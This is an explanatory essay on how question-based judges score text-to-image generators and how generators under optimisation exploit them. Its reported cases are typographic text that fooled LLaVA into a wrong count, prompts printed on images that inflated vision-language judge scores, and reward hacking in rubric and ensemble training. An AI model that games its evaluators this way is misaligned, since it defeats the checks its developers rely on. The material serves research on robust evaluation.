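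A wrong colour also lowers the image's score. An image of four red bicycles in front of three plastic cows gets a no to "Are the bicycles white?" and scores 0.86. The judge at least records the fault, though whether the penalty is large enough depends on how the answers are combined.

Swapped colours are easy to catch when the objects are of different kinds. Suppose the prompt is "a red cube and a blue sphere" and the image shows a blue cube and a red sphere. The answers to "Is there a cube?" and "Is there a sphere?" are yes, but the answers to "Is the cube red?" and "Is the sphere blue?" are no. Checking only for something red and something blue would miss the swap.

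### A swap that every question allows

The swap is harder to catch when the two coloured objects are of the same kind. Consider "a boy on a red bicycle and a girl on a white bicycle", with these questions:

- Is there a boy?
- Is there a girl?
- Is there a bicycle?
- Is one bicycle red?
- Is one bicycle white?
- Is the boy on a bicycle?
- Is the girl on a bicycle?

If the image puts the boy on the white bicycle and the girl on the red one, the correct answer to every question is still yes. Even a model with perfect vision would accept this literal-satisfaction cheat.

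Some logical notation shows where the information goes. For the boy, the prompt requires

∃x (bicycle(x) ∧ red(x) ∧ boy rides x),

which means that some single object x is a bicycle, is red and has the boy riding it. The separate questions test three weaker statements:

- ∃x bicycle(x)
- ∃x (bicycle(x) ∧ red(x))
- ∃x (bicycle(x) ∧ boy rides x)

The first formula implies the other three, but those three together do not imply the first, because each can be true of a different bicycle. With dependencies, the judge is asked about colour and rider only after finding a bicycle, but nothing requires both questions to be about the same bicycle. The questions about the happy person on the phone had the same problem.

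The question "Is the boy on the red bicycle?" would catch the swap. But it combines a colour with a relation, so it isn't atomic by the strict standard that the paper applies to the blue motorcycle. A question writer who follows the rule closely may therefore leave out a question needed to check the image against the prompt.

Literal wording causes trouble in simpler cases too. One prompt in *Davidsonian Scene Graph* asked for a sign that says "no dogs". When asked whether the sign in one image said this, the answering model answered yes and human raters answered no. The paper explains that the humans took the question to mean whether the sign said only "no dogs". The model's answer is defensible, but it allows extra lettering that the prompt's writer probably didn't want.

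### When the judge looks at the wrong object

A vision-language model can also answer a well-worded question wrongly by attaching an attribute to the wrong object. *Diagnosing Dense Same-Class Attribute Misbinding in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes how a model may find the right object and still report its neighbour's attribute. In the bicycle example, the judge would call the boy's white bicycle red because the girl's is red. This judge error would produce a wrong answer even to the question "Is the boy on the red bicycle?".

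*Visual Structures Helps Visual Reasoning* (2025) tested GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and two other models on generated scenes of 10 to 20 objects. It reports that models often swap attributes in complex scenes, typically when objects share some features but differ in others, as similar bicycles in a row would.

*SANEval* (2026) partly solves this problem. It detects each object, crops the image to remove most of the surroundings, and asks an open question such as "what color is the stop sign?". Because the question does not mention the expected colour, an image can no longer benefit from the judge's general tendency to say yes. A missing object scores zero, as under the stricter dependency rule. However, separate crops of the bicycles would not show who is riding which, so the judge still needs a question about the whole scene.

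### Ross and colleagues: nearly every right answer is yes

In *What makes a good metric?*, Ross, Hall and colleagues (2024) tested whether CLIPScore, TIFA, Davidsonian Scene Graph and VPEval have construct validity, meaning that they measure only the match between text and image. VPEval is a decomposed judge that adds an object detector and a text reader. The prompts came from the photo-caption collection COCO and from Winoground, with 11,525 and 769 images per generator respectively. For all three decomposed judges, Llama 2 wrote the questions and BLIP-2 answered them.

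On the COCO prompts, the correct answer was yes for 99.7% of TIFA's yes/no questions and all of the Davidsonian Scene Graph questions. For TIFA's multiple-choice questions, the first option was correct 94.0% of the time. A program that always answered yes would therefore give every image full marks on the Davidsonian questions, whatever the image showed. Vision-language models are known to favour yes, so a high score may partly reflect this bias.

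A judge that wrongly answers yes for some images but not others is dangerous under optimisation. One that always answered yes would be useless but harmless, because all images would tie. Ross and colleagues suggest adding questions whose right answer is no. In the running example, "Are the bicycles red?" would expose a judge that always answers yes. Shuffling the answer options would deal with the bias towards the first one.

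Their tests of whether the judges use the image at all gave mixed results. Pairing each prompt with a random image sharply lowered the scores of all the metrics, so the answering model was using the picture. But replacing that model with a text-only model that never saw an image lowered the scores only slightly. The most likely explanation is that a text-only model guesses yes, which is nearly always the right answer. This is a serious problem for the absolute scores, but it does not mean that the original judges ignored the images.

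Another of their findings seems weaker. On COCO, the number of questions correlated with the score at between −0.92 and −0.97, and they suggest that one might therefore skip the vision step. Longer prompts produce more questions and are also harder to draw, so a negative correlation is unsurprising. When a developer picks among images for one prompt, every image gets the same questions, so the number of questions cannot help choose between them.

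### T2IScoreScore: ordering images by their errors

*Who Evaluates the Evaluations?* (Saxon, Jahara and colleagues, 2024) introduces T2IScoreScore, a test that is closer to selection because it compares many images for the same prompt. It has 165 prompts and about 2,800 images. Annotators arranged each prompt's images in a graph according to their errors. For "a boy in a green shirt poses with some fruit", one branch leads from correct images to images without fruit, and another to images with a blue shirt. Both branches then lead to images with both errors. The test does not rank the missing fruit against the wrong shirt, since people could reasonably disagree about which is worse.

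The ordering score is the rank correlation between the judge's scores and the number of errors, signed so that higher is better. The separation score uses the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, which measures how little the judge's scores for neighbouring groups of images overlap. The table gives both as percentages. "Real errors" is the subset in which the mistakes arose naturally when generators produced images from a prompt.

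| Judge | Answering model | Ordering, all | Ordering, real errors | Separation, all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIPScore | none | 71.4 | 69.3 | 90.7 |
| ALIGNScore | none | 73.9 | 62.6 | 92.8 |
| TIFA | mPLUG | 71.0 | 68.2 | 80.6 |
| TIFA | GPT-4V | 77.9 | 69.5 | 83.2 |
| Davidsonian Scene Graph | mPLUG | 70.4 | 58.4 | 78.4 |
| Davidsonian Scene Graph | GPT-4V | 79.6 | 73.0 | 84.2 |

CLIPScore and ALIGNScore compare numerical representations of the prompt and the image, without using questions. They nearly matched the decomposed judges at ordering and beat them at separation, with a tiny fraction of the computation. Saxon and colleagues conclude that these metrics are sufficient or even preferable for detecting objective errors.

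The ordering result is a fair challenge to decomposition, especially since the authors note that their treatment of ties favours judges with few distinct scores. The separation result is less convincing. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic ignores direction, so a judge gets credit even for scoring the worse group higher. It also favours continuous scores when groups are small, and these groups average 3.4 images. With two groups of three images, a judge that assigned random decimals would have an expected separation of about 57%, while one that gave all six images the same score would get zero. Some of CLIPScore's advantage may come from having fewer ties.

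Saxon and colleagues also see diminishing returns from better answering models. Their table supports this for TIFA, which gained only 1.3 points on real errors when GPT-4V replaced mPLUG, but not for Davidsonian Scene Graph, which gained 14.6. They did not test VQAScore, so the results do not show whether one question ranks images with such errors better than many.

### Twelve metrics on eight kinds of prompt

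Kasaei, Aghayari and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Evaluators*, do include VQAScore. They compared 12 metrics with existing human ratings of 2,400 generated images, divided by what the prompt tests. The figures are Spearman correlations:

| Prompts about | TIFA | Davidsonian Scene Graph | VQAScore | Best of the 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | 0.684 | 0.599 | 0.678 | 0.772 |
| Shape | 0.336 | 0.388 | 0.405 | 0.520 |
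| Texture | 0.423 | 0.628 | 0.701 | 0.734 |
| Position in 2D | 0.311 | 0.328 | 0.533 | 0.533 |
| Position in 3D | 0.195 | 0.427 | 0.339 | 0.427 |
| Other relations | 0.351 | 0.470 | 0.495 | 0.535 |
| Counting | 0.526 | 0.469 | 0.473 | 0.526 |
| Complex prompts | 0.519 | 0.411 | 0.638 | 0.638 |

VQAScore beat Davidsonian Scene Graph in seven of the eight categories, though only barely on counting, and beat TIFA in six. Its lead over both was clearest on complex prompts and 2D positions, where the parts of a prompt have to fit together. If the judges used different answering models, that difference accounts for part of these gaps.

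Metrics based on decomposition were still the best in three categories: TIFA for counting, Davidsonian Scene Graph for 3D positions and DA Score for colour. DA Score uses questions about pairs of objects and attributes to test whether they belong together. ImageReward, a model trained on human preferences that uses no questions, was the best for shape and texture.

Kasaei and colleagues also found that scores from all the question-based metrics, including VQAScore, cluster near 1.0. They warn that this makes the stronger candidates harder to tell apart, and best-of-n selection depends on telling them apart. All the images came from older generators, mostly versions of Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 2, so the test provides little evidence about the subtler errors of newer ones.

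### The human ratings differ too

Agreement with humans also depends on who the raters are and what they are asked to do. TIFA with mPLUG-large correlated at 0.60 with the ratings its developers collected. *Davidsonian Scene Graph* reports only 0.35 for the same combination on the same 160 prompts, with largely the same images but new raters. On the new ratings, the Davidsonian questions correlated more strongly than TIFA's with mPLUG-large (0.46 against 0.35) and PaLI (0.57 against 0.43), but slightly less strongly with InstructBLIP (0.44 against 0.46).

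In *Revisiting Text-to-Image Evaluation with Gecko*, Wiles, Zhang and colleagues (2025) collected over 100,000 annotations for about 2,000 prompts and four generators. They used four rating methods: an overall score, marks on individual words of the prompt, answers to Davidsonian questions, and side-by-side comparisons of two images. On one set of prompts, Imagen ranked last by overall score, but Stable Diffusion 1.5 ranked last by the Davidsonian questions.

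Wiles and colleagues found that a metric can do well under one rating method and worse under another. They also built a new question-based judge, which they report was on average 40.5% better than earlier interpretable judges at choosing between two images. A poor result for TIFA or Davidsonian Scene Graph therefore doesn't show that decomposition works poorly in general. A good correlation with one set of ratings is also limited evidence, particularly if the annotators answered the same kind of questions as the judge.

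### Old answering models and faults in the questions

Many of the weak results come from vision-language models that are several years old. In *Davidsonian Scene Graph*, PaLI agreed with human answers on 83.6% of colour questions, but only 67.4% of counting questions and 13.7% of questions about lettering. It answered yes to nearly any question about lettering if the image contained some text. On prompts that test counting, Stable Diffusion 2.1 averaged 70.4% when PaLI answered the questions and 48.0% when humans did. Training a generator against PaLI would therefore have often rewarded images that didn't meet the requirements.

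GPT-4V's gains on T2IScoreScore suggest that better models reduce some of these errors, and Soft-TIFA pairs single-atom questions with a much newer model. But the 2026 work on misbinding shows that visual errors persist, at least in crowded scenes with similar objects.

A better answering model would not fix the flaws in the questions. An image in which the boy and girl had swapped bicycles could still pass, and the right answer to nearly every question would still be yes. The Davidsonian rules also require the questions to cover everything in the prompt and nothing else, and the instructions forbid the language model to add anything the prompt does not explicitly describe. This prevents the judge from inventing requirements, but it also means the questions will inevitably miss defects the prompt does not mention, such as the melted wheels.

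## How many answers must be wrong: a calculation for one question and for many

An image that does not match its prompt needs only one wrong answer to fool a single-question judge, but it seems to need seven to fool a judge that asks seven questions. This argument for splitting the prompt has four premises:

- The judge seldom gives a false yes to a narrow question.
- A bad image needs a false yes to every question.
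- Errors on different questions are independent, so a false yes to one makes a false yes to another no more likely.
- A single no is enough to sink the score.

Suppose that when the right answer is no, the judge says yes 8% of the time. This rate is illustrative, as are the others in these calculations unless a source is named. The chance of seven false yeses is then

0.08⁷ ≈ 0.00000002,

or about 2 in 100 million. A single question with the same error rate would pass 8 bad images in 100, so seven questions look almost four million times safer.

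An 8% error rate is at least plausible. The model that Ban and colleagues chose for their checklist judge answered 91.9% of 1,810 questions correctly. But its errors include false noes as well as false yeses, and the figure averages over easy and hard questions. If a judge gives a false yes to 2% of colour questions and 30% of counting questions, selection will mostly let through images with wrong counts. The checklist is no better than its counting question at catching an image whose only fault is a wrong count.

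### Two wrong counts need only two wrong answers

A picture of a teapot would need seven false yeses to pass as four white bicycles in front of three plastic cows, but competent generators seldom get all seven atoms wrong. The FLUX.1-dev image in the first section got five atoms right and both counts wrong, so it needed only two false yeses, which has a probability of 0.08², or 0.64%. An image that fails one atom passes 8% of the time, the same rate as with the single question.

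Selection gives the judge many chances to make this mistake. Let q be the chance that one bad image gets a false pass. The judge correctly rejects that image with probability 1 − q and rejects all of n such images with probability (1 − q)ⁿ, if its errors on different images are independent. The chance that at least one gets through is therefore

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ.

| Atoms each image fails | One image | 9 images | 100 images | 1,000 images |
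|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8% | 53% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 2 | 0.64% | 5.6% | 47% | 99.8% |
| 3 | 0.05% | 0.5% | 5.0% | 40% |
| 7 | 0.000002% | 0.00002% | 0.0002% | 0.002% |

Splitting the prompt into many questions therefore protects very well against images that get everything wrong, but much less well against near misses, which make up most of a good generator's failures.

False passes do less harm when many right images also pass. Suppose the judge accepts every right image and 0.64% of the wrong ones. Under the rule that Xu and colleagues proved for unlimited retries, the odds that the returned image is right are 156 to 1 if half of the generator's images are right. If only one image in 1,000 is right, the odds fall to about 1 to 6, so most returned images are false passes. False passes therefore do the most harm on hard prompts, where a developer most needs to search.

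Programmers face the same problem when they use unit tests, automatic checks that each test one behaviour of a program. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, studied language models that rewrite a program until it passes such tests. More attempts cannot lower the test suite's false-positive rate, so accuracy has a ceiling however much computing power the developer uses. With a penalty for wrong programs that passed, the best number of attempts was often below ten.

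### How hard best-of-n selection pushes

Researchers often measure optimisation pressure by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which describes how far the selected outputs have moved from the generator's original distribution. For best-of-n selection it has a simple formula. Let u be the share of the generator's images that score lower than a given image. For a randomly generated image, u is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The best of n images has a rank below u only if all n do, which happens with probability uⁿ, so its density is n·uⁿ⁻¹. The KL divergence is the average logarithm of the ratio between the new density and the old one:

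KL = log n + (n − 1) · average of log u = log n − (n − 1)/n.

The last step holds because log u averages −1/n for the best of n images. With natural logarithms, the result is in nats: 1.3 for the best of 9 images, 3.6 for the best of 100 and 5.9 for the best of 1,000. It grows slowly, but the chance of a false pass for images with two failed atoms rises from 5.6% with 9 images to 99.8% with 1,000.

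The derivation assumes that no two images tie. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) proves that the formula is an upper bound in general. For a checklist with hard yes/no answers, the true divergence can be much lower. If one image in ten gets full marks and the developer picks at random among those, the divergence cannot exceed log 10, about 2.3 nats, however many images the generator produces.

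KL divergence is a poor way to compare selection with training. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) found that reinforcement learning needed a much larger divergence than best-of-n selection, both to improve results at first and to make them worse later.

### One image that fools every question

The same vision-language model usually answers all the questions about an image, and the judge used by Ban and colleagues answers them in a single call by default. Anything that confuses the model about the whole image could therefore affect every answer. A caption in the image that repeats the prompt, or a scene so cluttered that the model assumes the bicycles and cows are in it somewhere, might do this.

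Suppose that 0.5% of images contain something that fools all seven answers, and that errors are otherwise independent. An image that fails every atom then gets a false pass with probability

0.005 + 0.995 × 0.08⁷ ≈ 0.005.

Among 1,000 such images, the probability that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 99%. Seven questions are still 16 times safer than one question with an 8% error rate, but not four million times safer. Asking thirty questions would not help, because the 0.5% does not depend on the number of questions.

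A developer could easily overlook this weakness. In the example, the correlation between errors on any two questions is only about 0.05. A common formula converts the average correlation ρ into an effective number of independent votes:

effective votes = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ).

The formula gives 5.3 for the seven questions, but 5.3 independent questions with the same error rate would all be wrong together on about two images in a million, while the seven questions are all wrong together on five in a thousand. The formula describes how much averaging reduces noise, whereas a cheat depends on how often all the answers are wrong at once.

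Measurements on language models suggest that shared errors are common. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven families judge how pairs of sentences relate, for instance whether one contradicts the other. 100 people had also judged each pair. On 51 of 1,000 pairs, all nine models disagreed with the majority of people, while independent errors would have produced fewer than one such pair. The average correlation between errors was 0.39, so the nine judges were worth about 2.2 independent votes. More sophisticated methods of weighting the votes closed at most 11% of the gap to the accuracy that independent judges would have reached.

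Changing the prompt may not help much either. *SynthAVE* (2026) used 21 combinations of models and prompts to check labels for online shops, and estimates that they were equivalent to about 2.6 independent votes. Errors had a correlation of 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 between families, so changing the prompt added less than changing the family. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), ten judges were equivalent to 3.5 independent ones, and changing the model family, prompt style or training seed did not eliminate the shared errors. Better models might make fewer mistakes, but not more independent ones, since *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that more accurate models agree with each other more often when they are wrong.

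*When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) proves that the average correlation can also understate how often all judges fail together. In its test of 67 models, they were all wrong on 5.2% of maths problems, compared with the 2.3% predicted from the correlations between pairs. The size of this gap is uncertain because it rests on only 17 problems.

All these experiments tested different models on the same text question, whereas with a checklist one model answers different questions about the same image. The correlations could be lower for a checklist, because counting cows and naming a colour require different skills, or higher, because the model and the image are the same. The measured correlations should not be applied to images, but assuming independence would need evidence too, and the figure of 2 in 100 million depends most heavily on that assumption.

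### What one bad answer costs under each rule

The fourth premise, that a single "no" makes the whole score low, depends on the aggregation rule. Suppose six answers have a probability of 0.95 and the seventh, about the number of bicycles, has 0.2. The table compares this image with one whose seven answers all have 0.95. The veto rule gives zero if any probability is below 0.5 and the arithmetic mean otherwise.

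| Rule | Seven answers at 0.95 | Six at 0.95, one at 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 0.95 | 0.84 |
| Geometric mean | 0.95 | 0.76 |
| Product | 0.70 | 0.15 |
| Minimum | 0.95 | 0.20 |
| Veto | 0.95 | 0 |

In best-of-n selection, the product and the geometric mean always pick the same image, even though the product gives much lower scores, because taking the seventh root doesn't change the ranking. They can differ in training, where the distances between scores affect the size of each update. For selection, the choice that matters is between either of these and the arithmetic mean. Soft-TIFA offers both kinds of mean.

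Under an arithmetic mean, each added question reduces the penalty for failing any one of them. A complete failure lowers the score by 1/7, or 0.14, on a list of seven questions, but by only 0.03 on a list of thirty, and the optimiser can then recover the loss elsewhere. Take one image with 0.95 on every question, and another with 0.2 for the number of bicycles and 0.99 for everything else. The second image scores 0.88 with seven questions, which is below the first image's 0.95, but 0.96 with thirty. It then ranks higher despite having the wrong number of bicycles, because the answers about things that were already right are slightly more confident.

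The geometric mean and the product also allow this trade, but only on longer lists. In the same example, they give the image with the wrong count the higher score once the list reaches 39 questions. A minimum or a veto never allows it, because no number of good answers can make up for the bad one.

A strict rule also magnifies the effect of the judge's false noes. If the judge wrongly says no to 8% of satisfied atoms, independently, a perfect image gets seven yeses with probability 0.92⁷, or 56%. With thirty questions, that probability falls to 8%, so a veto would reject 92% of perfect images, whereas an arithmetic mean would deduct only a thirtieth of the full score for each mistake. In GRPO, the generator learns nothing from a group in which every image is rejected. The images that pass will tend to be those that show every atom plainly, so a strict rule may also push the generator towards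 stiff compositions in which nothing overlaps.

Adding questions about other atoms does not make a strict rule better at telling a right image from one that fails a single atom. With seven questions and an 8% error rate on each, the judge accepts a right image with probability 0.92⁷ and a near miss with probability 0.08 × 0.92⁶. The right image is 11.5 times as likely to pass, and this ratio is the same with thirty questions because the extra factors cancel out. Only a lower error rate on the failed atom, or a second independent question about it, would raise the ratio.

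### What ensembles of reward models have shown

Language-model researchers have for several years tested a related defence called an ensemble. It combines the scores of several reward models, which are programs, usually fitted to human choices, that score a language model's answers. The hope is that when one reward model scores a bad answer too highly, the others will not.

Gao and colleagues measured what happens without an ensemble. A large "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters stood in for human judgement and labelled the training data for smaller models. They then selected or trained against one of the smaller models and tracked the gold score. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, the gold score under best-of-n selection followed

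gold score = d(α − βd),

where α and β depend on the smaller model. The score rises at first, peaks at d = α/(2β) and then falls. Larger reward models had a smaller β, so the decline was gentler. The formula, which they fitted on up to 1,000 samples, also predicted the results for up to 60,000.

Gao and colleagues attribute the decline mainly to outputs unlike those in the reward model's training data, where its score no longer tracks quality. They show that if the error were only independent, well-behaved noise, the true score should keep rising with the measured one, but more slowly. More training data helps. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) finds that performance grows roughly as √min(log M, K), where M is the number of comparisons in the training data and K is the KL budget. Once K exceeds roughly log M, a larger budget brings no further gain unless the data grow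 too.

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, used a similar set-up with five reward models that differed only in their random seeds. They compared the mean score, the lowest score, and the mean minus a penalty for disagreement. In best-of-n selection with up to 12,500 samples, the gold score did not decline with the lowest score or the penalised mean, but it did with the plain mean when 25% of the training labels were wrong. In reinforcement learning, the lowest score and the penalised mean reduced the decline, and adding a small penalty on KL divergence prevented it. A single reward model needed a KL penalty 20 times as large, which noticeably hurt performance.

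These results favour strict aggregation, but Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, found that the aggregation rule made little difference when they used real human preferences. The plain mean usually did about as well as any other rule. The team also used ensembles of five reward models, which worked better when the models differed from the start of pretraining on general text than when they differed only in fine-tuning. For summaries picked by the largest reward models, the win rate over the unoptimised language model was 85.3% with a single reward model, 87.3% with the less diverse ensemble and 90% with the more diverse one.

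All five members of even the diverse ensemble shared some weaknesses. About 8% of the answers in the preference data for a chat assistant were lists, but after training against the ensemble, roughly 50% of the assistant's answers were. Summaries doubled in length. Taking the lowest of the five scores doesn't help when all five are inflated, and neither does any other way of combining them. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that training moved the answers so far from the human examples that all the reward models made the same errors. They conclude that ensembles reduce reward hacking but don't eliminate it, which is consistent with the example of the 0.5% of images that wrongly pass every question.

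Later work has made both halves of that conclusion more precise. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that gains carry over to the true reward when the reward used for training is close enough to it on the original model's outputs, and uses this to explain why averaging helps. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, show what averaging leaves behind. For J judges whose errors have variance σ² and average correlation ρ, the variance of the mean error is

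σ² · (1/J + ρ(J − 1)/J).

As J grows, this falls towards ρσ² rather than zero. If extreme errors are rare enough, the average overrating of the best of K outputs, apart from any fixed bias on that prompt, grows no faster than the square root of log K. Increasing K from 9 to 1,000 raises this limit by 77%.

The judges' scores provably cannot reveal an error that all the judges share. If an output is worse than it looks and every judge overrates it by exactly that much, the scores are identical to those of a better output judged correctly. Likewise, seven confident yeses could come from a good image or from one that fools the model on every question. Telling the two apart requires evidence from outside the judge, such as human ratings.

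The experiment closest to an image checklist is in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026). Four language models, including the one being trained, judged solutions to maths problems. The reward was the average logarithm of their probabilities of "Yes", which ranks outputs as a geometric mean does, so this was one of the stricter rules. Accuracy improved at first, but with longer training it fell while the reward kept rising.

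All the ensemble experiments used language models and text. They also combined several judges of one overall quality, whereas a checklist combines questions about different atoms. A shared bias towards long answers has no obvious counterpart in a question about the number of cows, so a checklist might hold up better under training than these ensembles did. But a checklist is even less diverse than the ensembles, because one model answers all its questions.

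### Faults that need no wrong answer

Every calculation so far has assumed that at least one question covers the fault. No question covers the melted wheels or garbled lettering, so the image with those faults needs no false yeses and passes with probability 0.08⁰ = 1, without any selection. It would still pass if the judge's error rate fell from 8% to zero, or with a veto or a second judge that asked the same questions. The same is true of a literal-satisfaction cheat such as the poster of bicycles.

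*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) separates the two kinds of failure in language models trained against a rubric, a written list of criteria. Using stronger models to check the criteria greatly reduced undeserved credit but did not eliminate it. Where the rubric omitted important faults, judges using it preferred the trained model's answers, while judges without it preferred the original model's.

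## Two training runs that exploited a single overall score

The error rates in the previous section were assumptions, but two published training runs show which weaknesses a generator found when its reward was one overall score for how well the image matched the prompt. In the first, from 2023, the generator learned to write the requested number into the picture. In the second, from 2026, the match score rose but did not penalise distorted or duplicated objects. Neither run trained against VQAScore itself, so both are evidence only about similar scores.

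### How a description became a reward

In *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning*, Black, Janner and colleagues (2023) trained Stable Diffusion v1.4 against several rewards, including one based on the vision-language model LLaVA. Their method, DDPO, works much like GRPO but compares each image's score with a running average for the same prompt instead of with the scores of a group.

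LLaVA did not see the prompt, and it did not answer a yes/no question. Black and colleagues asked it "what is happening in this image?", and it wrote a short description. They then compared the description with the prompt using BERTScore, which represents each word as a vector. For every word in the prompt, BERTScore finds the most similar word in the description, and the reward is the average of these similarities:

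reward = (1/N) · Σᵢ maxⱼ similarity(prompt wordᵢ, description wordⱼ),

where N is the number of words in the prompt.

Suppose the prompt is "six turtles" and LLaVA writes "a group of turtles in the sea". "Turtles" has an excellent match, but the closest word to "six" may be "group". If LLaVA writes "six turtles in the sea" instead, both words match and the reward is close to its maximum. Extra words in the description don't lower the reward, so adding a horse to the image wouldn't either, as long as the description still mentioned six turtles.

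Training with this reward made images of animals riding a bike, playing chess or washing dishes much more faithful to their prompts, even for "a dolphin riding a bike", which the original generator had never drawn correctly. Nearly all the images also became more like cartoons. Black and colleagues suggest that the generator may have learned from its original training images that such scenes are usually drawings, or that LLaVA may recognise simple cartoons more easily. If the second explanation is right, the generator was already adapting to its judge, though in a fairly harmless way.

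### "sixx ttutttas" above eight turtles

For prompts of the form "n animals", the generator wrote text that loosely resembled the number instead of drawing the right number of animals. One image has the words "sixx ttutttas" above a picture of eight turtles. Black and colleagues call this a typographic attack, the established name for readable text in an image that leads a vision model to describe the image incorrectly.

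The paper does not trace how the generator arrived at this trick, but an early image probably contained, by chance, stray lettering that LLaVA took for a number, and so scored above average for its prompt. Drawing exactly six turtles requires coordination across the whole picture, whereas a misspelt word takes up one corner and works with any number of turtles. The generator found the trick without LLaVA's gradient, using only scores based on LLaVA's descriptions.

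This was a judge error. The number of animals is a sound thing to check, but LLaVA got it wrong. Black and colleagues report that it interpreted the text in the image as the number of animals. If LLaVA had instead written that a sign above some turtles reads "six turtles", its description would have been accurate, but BERTScore would still have found both words. The fault would then lie in the comparison.

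The researchers illustrate the problem with example images but give no rate, so it is unclear how often the generator exploited the score or how soon it began to. They chose not to study over-optimisation further. For their other results, they looked through the saved versions of each generator and picked the last one before its images began to deteriorate. This is a sensible precaution, but it means they chose the stopping point by eye rather than by the reward. They also found no general way to prevent over-optimisation. Penalising drift from the original generator is common, but they cite Gao and colleagues' suggestion that this may do no more than stopping early.

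### Would separate questions have caught the turtles?

Black and colleagues suggested that a language model could write questions from the prompt and evaluate the answers, which is how TIFA works. They did not test this on the turtles, so what follows is inference.

A decomposed judge would ask something like "Are there turtles?" and "Are there six turtles?". The image does contain turtles, so the first answer should be yes. The exploit needs only the second answer to be wrong, and the same model would answer that question while looking at the same text. If the word "sixx" changed LLaVA's description of the scene, it could well change LLaVA's answer about the count. Making the second question depend on the first would not help, because yes is the correct answer to the first.

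Splitting the prompt would therefore probably not have stopped this cheat. It might have weakened the cheat a little, if a question about turtles directs the model's attention to the animals rather than the lettering. It would also have made the problem easier to diagnose. A developer who saw the count score rise sharply while the others barely moved would know which images to inspect and could check the count with a different tool.

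On longer prompts, a caption that repeats the whole prompt could cause the kind of shared error calculated in the previous section. The turtle example suggests that the generator would not need to spell the caption correctly.

A method that derives its questions from the prompt "six turtles" would not produce the obvious remedy, which is to ask whether the image contains lettering that the prompt did not request. Someone has to notice the cheat before adding that question, as with the hack detectors that Ban and colleagues later added to their checklist reward.

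### Misleading text and newer judges

LLaVA was an early model. Its successors have improved, but tests from 2025 and 2026 still found the weakness in most of the models they covered.

The test closest to this case is *Fooling the LVLM Judges* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2025), which asked eight vision-language models to score 500 generated images from 0 to 5, then to score them again with the prompt printed on top. The average score rose for all eight judges and in all five kinds of scene. The rise was 4% to 7% for GPT-4.1 and 5% to 44% for the much smaller LLaVA-OneVision-7B.

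Hwang and colleagues tried five positions for the text and report the one that worked best for each judge and kind of scene. This overstates the effect of text in an arbitrary place, and chance may account for part of the smallest increases. But the best position is more relevant to optimisation, because training a generator also involves trying many placements and reinforcing those that score well.

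Hwang and colleagues told GPT-4.1-mini to disregard superficial changes to the image, but printed prompts still raised its scores by 5.3%, compared with 5.8% without the warning. When they asked it to reason step by step, the rise was 6.0%. Drawing boxes around the objects also raised GPT-4o's average scores, by 49% to 80% for people, animals and indoor scenes. In another test, they asked GPT-4.1-mini to choose the better of two images made for the same prompt. In four of the five kinds of scene, images that had won no more often than their rivals won more often after a manipulation of this sort. This matters for best-of-n selection and GRPO because both depend on how images for the same prompt compare.

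*SCAM* (Westerhoff, Purelku and colleagues, 2025) measured plain recognition. Nine people photographed objects beside a sticky note with an unrelated handwritten word, such as a clock beside the word "taxi". A model then had to choose whether the picture showed the object or the thing named on the note. LLaVA-1.6 with 7 billion parameters was right 97.5% of the time when the note was blank and 58.4% when it carried the word. GPT-4o fell only from 99.5% to 96.8%. Larger models were generally more robust, but a Llama model with 90 billion parameters fell to 71.0%, while a LLaVA model with 34 billion scored 84.9%.

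The wrong word was always one of the two options in that test, so it bore directly on the question. *QuISE* (Lu, Yin and Huang, 2026) shows how much that relevance matters. On 600 images, misleading text cut the average accuracy of two open models from 88.9% to 57.1%. Blurring, rotating or restyling the text raised accuracy only to 64.6%, while changing or removing its meaning raised it to 86.6%. In a further experiment with other words in place of the misleading text, words unrelated to the question had little effect, even if they fitted the scene.

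A decomposed judge is only partly protected against this. The word "six" shouldn't affect the answer to a question about the turtles' colour, so a short piece of text can't corrupt a whole checklist. But it can still affect the answer to the count question, and training gives a generator many chances to be rewarded for adding words that raise the scores on particular questions.

Lu and colleagues also propose a defence that finds text that might affect the answer, replaces it with irrelevant words in two different ways, and accepts the new answer only if both edited images lead to it. Across four models, the defence corrected 68% to 75% of the errors caused by the text and made about 1% or less of the correct answers wrong. They tested the defence on questions about existing images. A generator trained against the defended judge could still learn from text that causes errors despite the defence.

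All of these models date from 2025 or earlier, and the strongest current ones may resist such text better. But judges used in training are often small open models, because they have to score many images.

### Janus-Pro trained on four rewards

The second case involves a fault that a judge with perfect eyesight could also miss. Hong and colleagues trained Janus-Pro, a model that both interprets and generates images, for about 3,000 steps. They repeated the training with four different rewards:

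- HPS, a preference reward
- Grounding DINO, an object detector that checks for the objects in the prompt
- ORM, a vision-language model fine-tuned to say whether the image matches the prompt
- HPS and Grounding DINO together

ORM is the judge most like VQAScore, since both judge the whole prompt at once from the probability of an answer. As the generator trained on ORM, its ORM score rose steadily, but its scores for human preference, beauty and technical image quality fell. The generators trained on ORM or the object detector drifted towards simpler scenes with the requested objects in the centre. Such scenes plausibly score higher with either judge because objects are easier to recognise in plain view, without a busy background.

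Hong and colleagues monitored VQAScore during training but never optimised it, and it did not rise consistently under any of the rewards. If the ORM-trained generator had become much better at following prompts, VQAScore would probably have risen too. The lack of a trend suggests that some of the gain was specific to ORM, although VQAScore may also have been too lenient to reflect an improvement. The run does not show how VQAScore would have held up as the reward.

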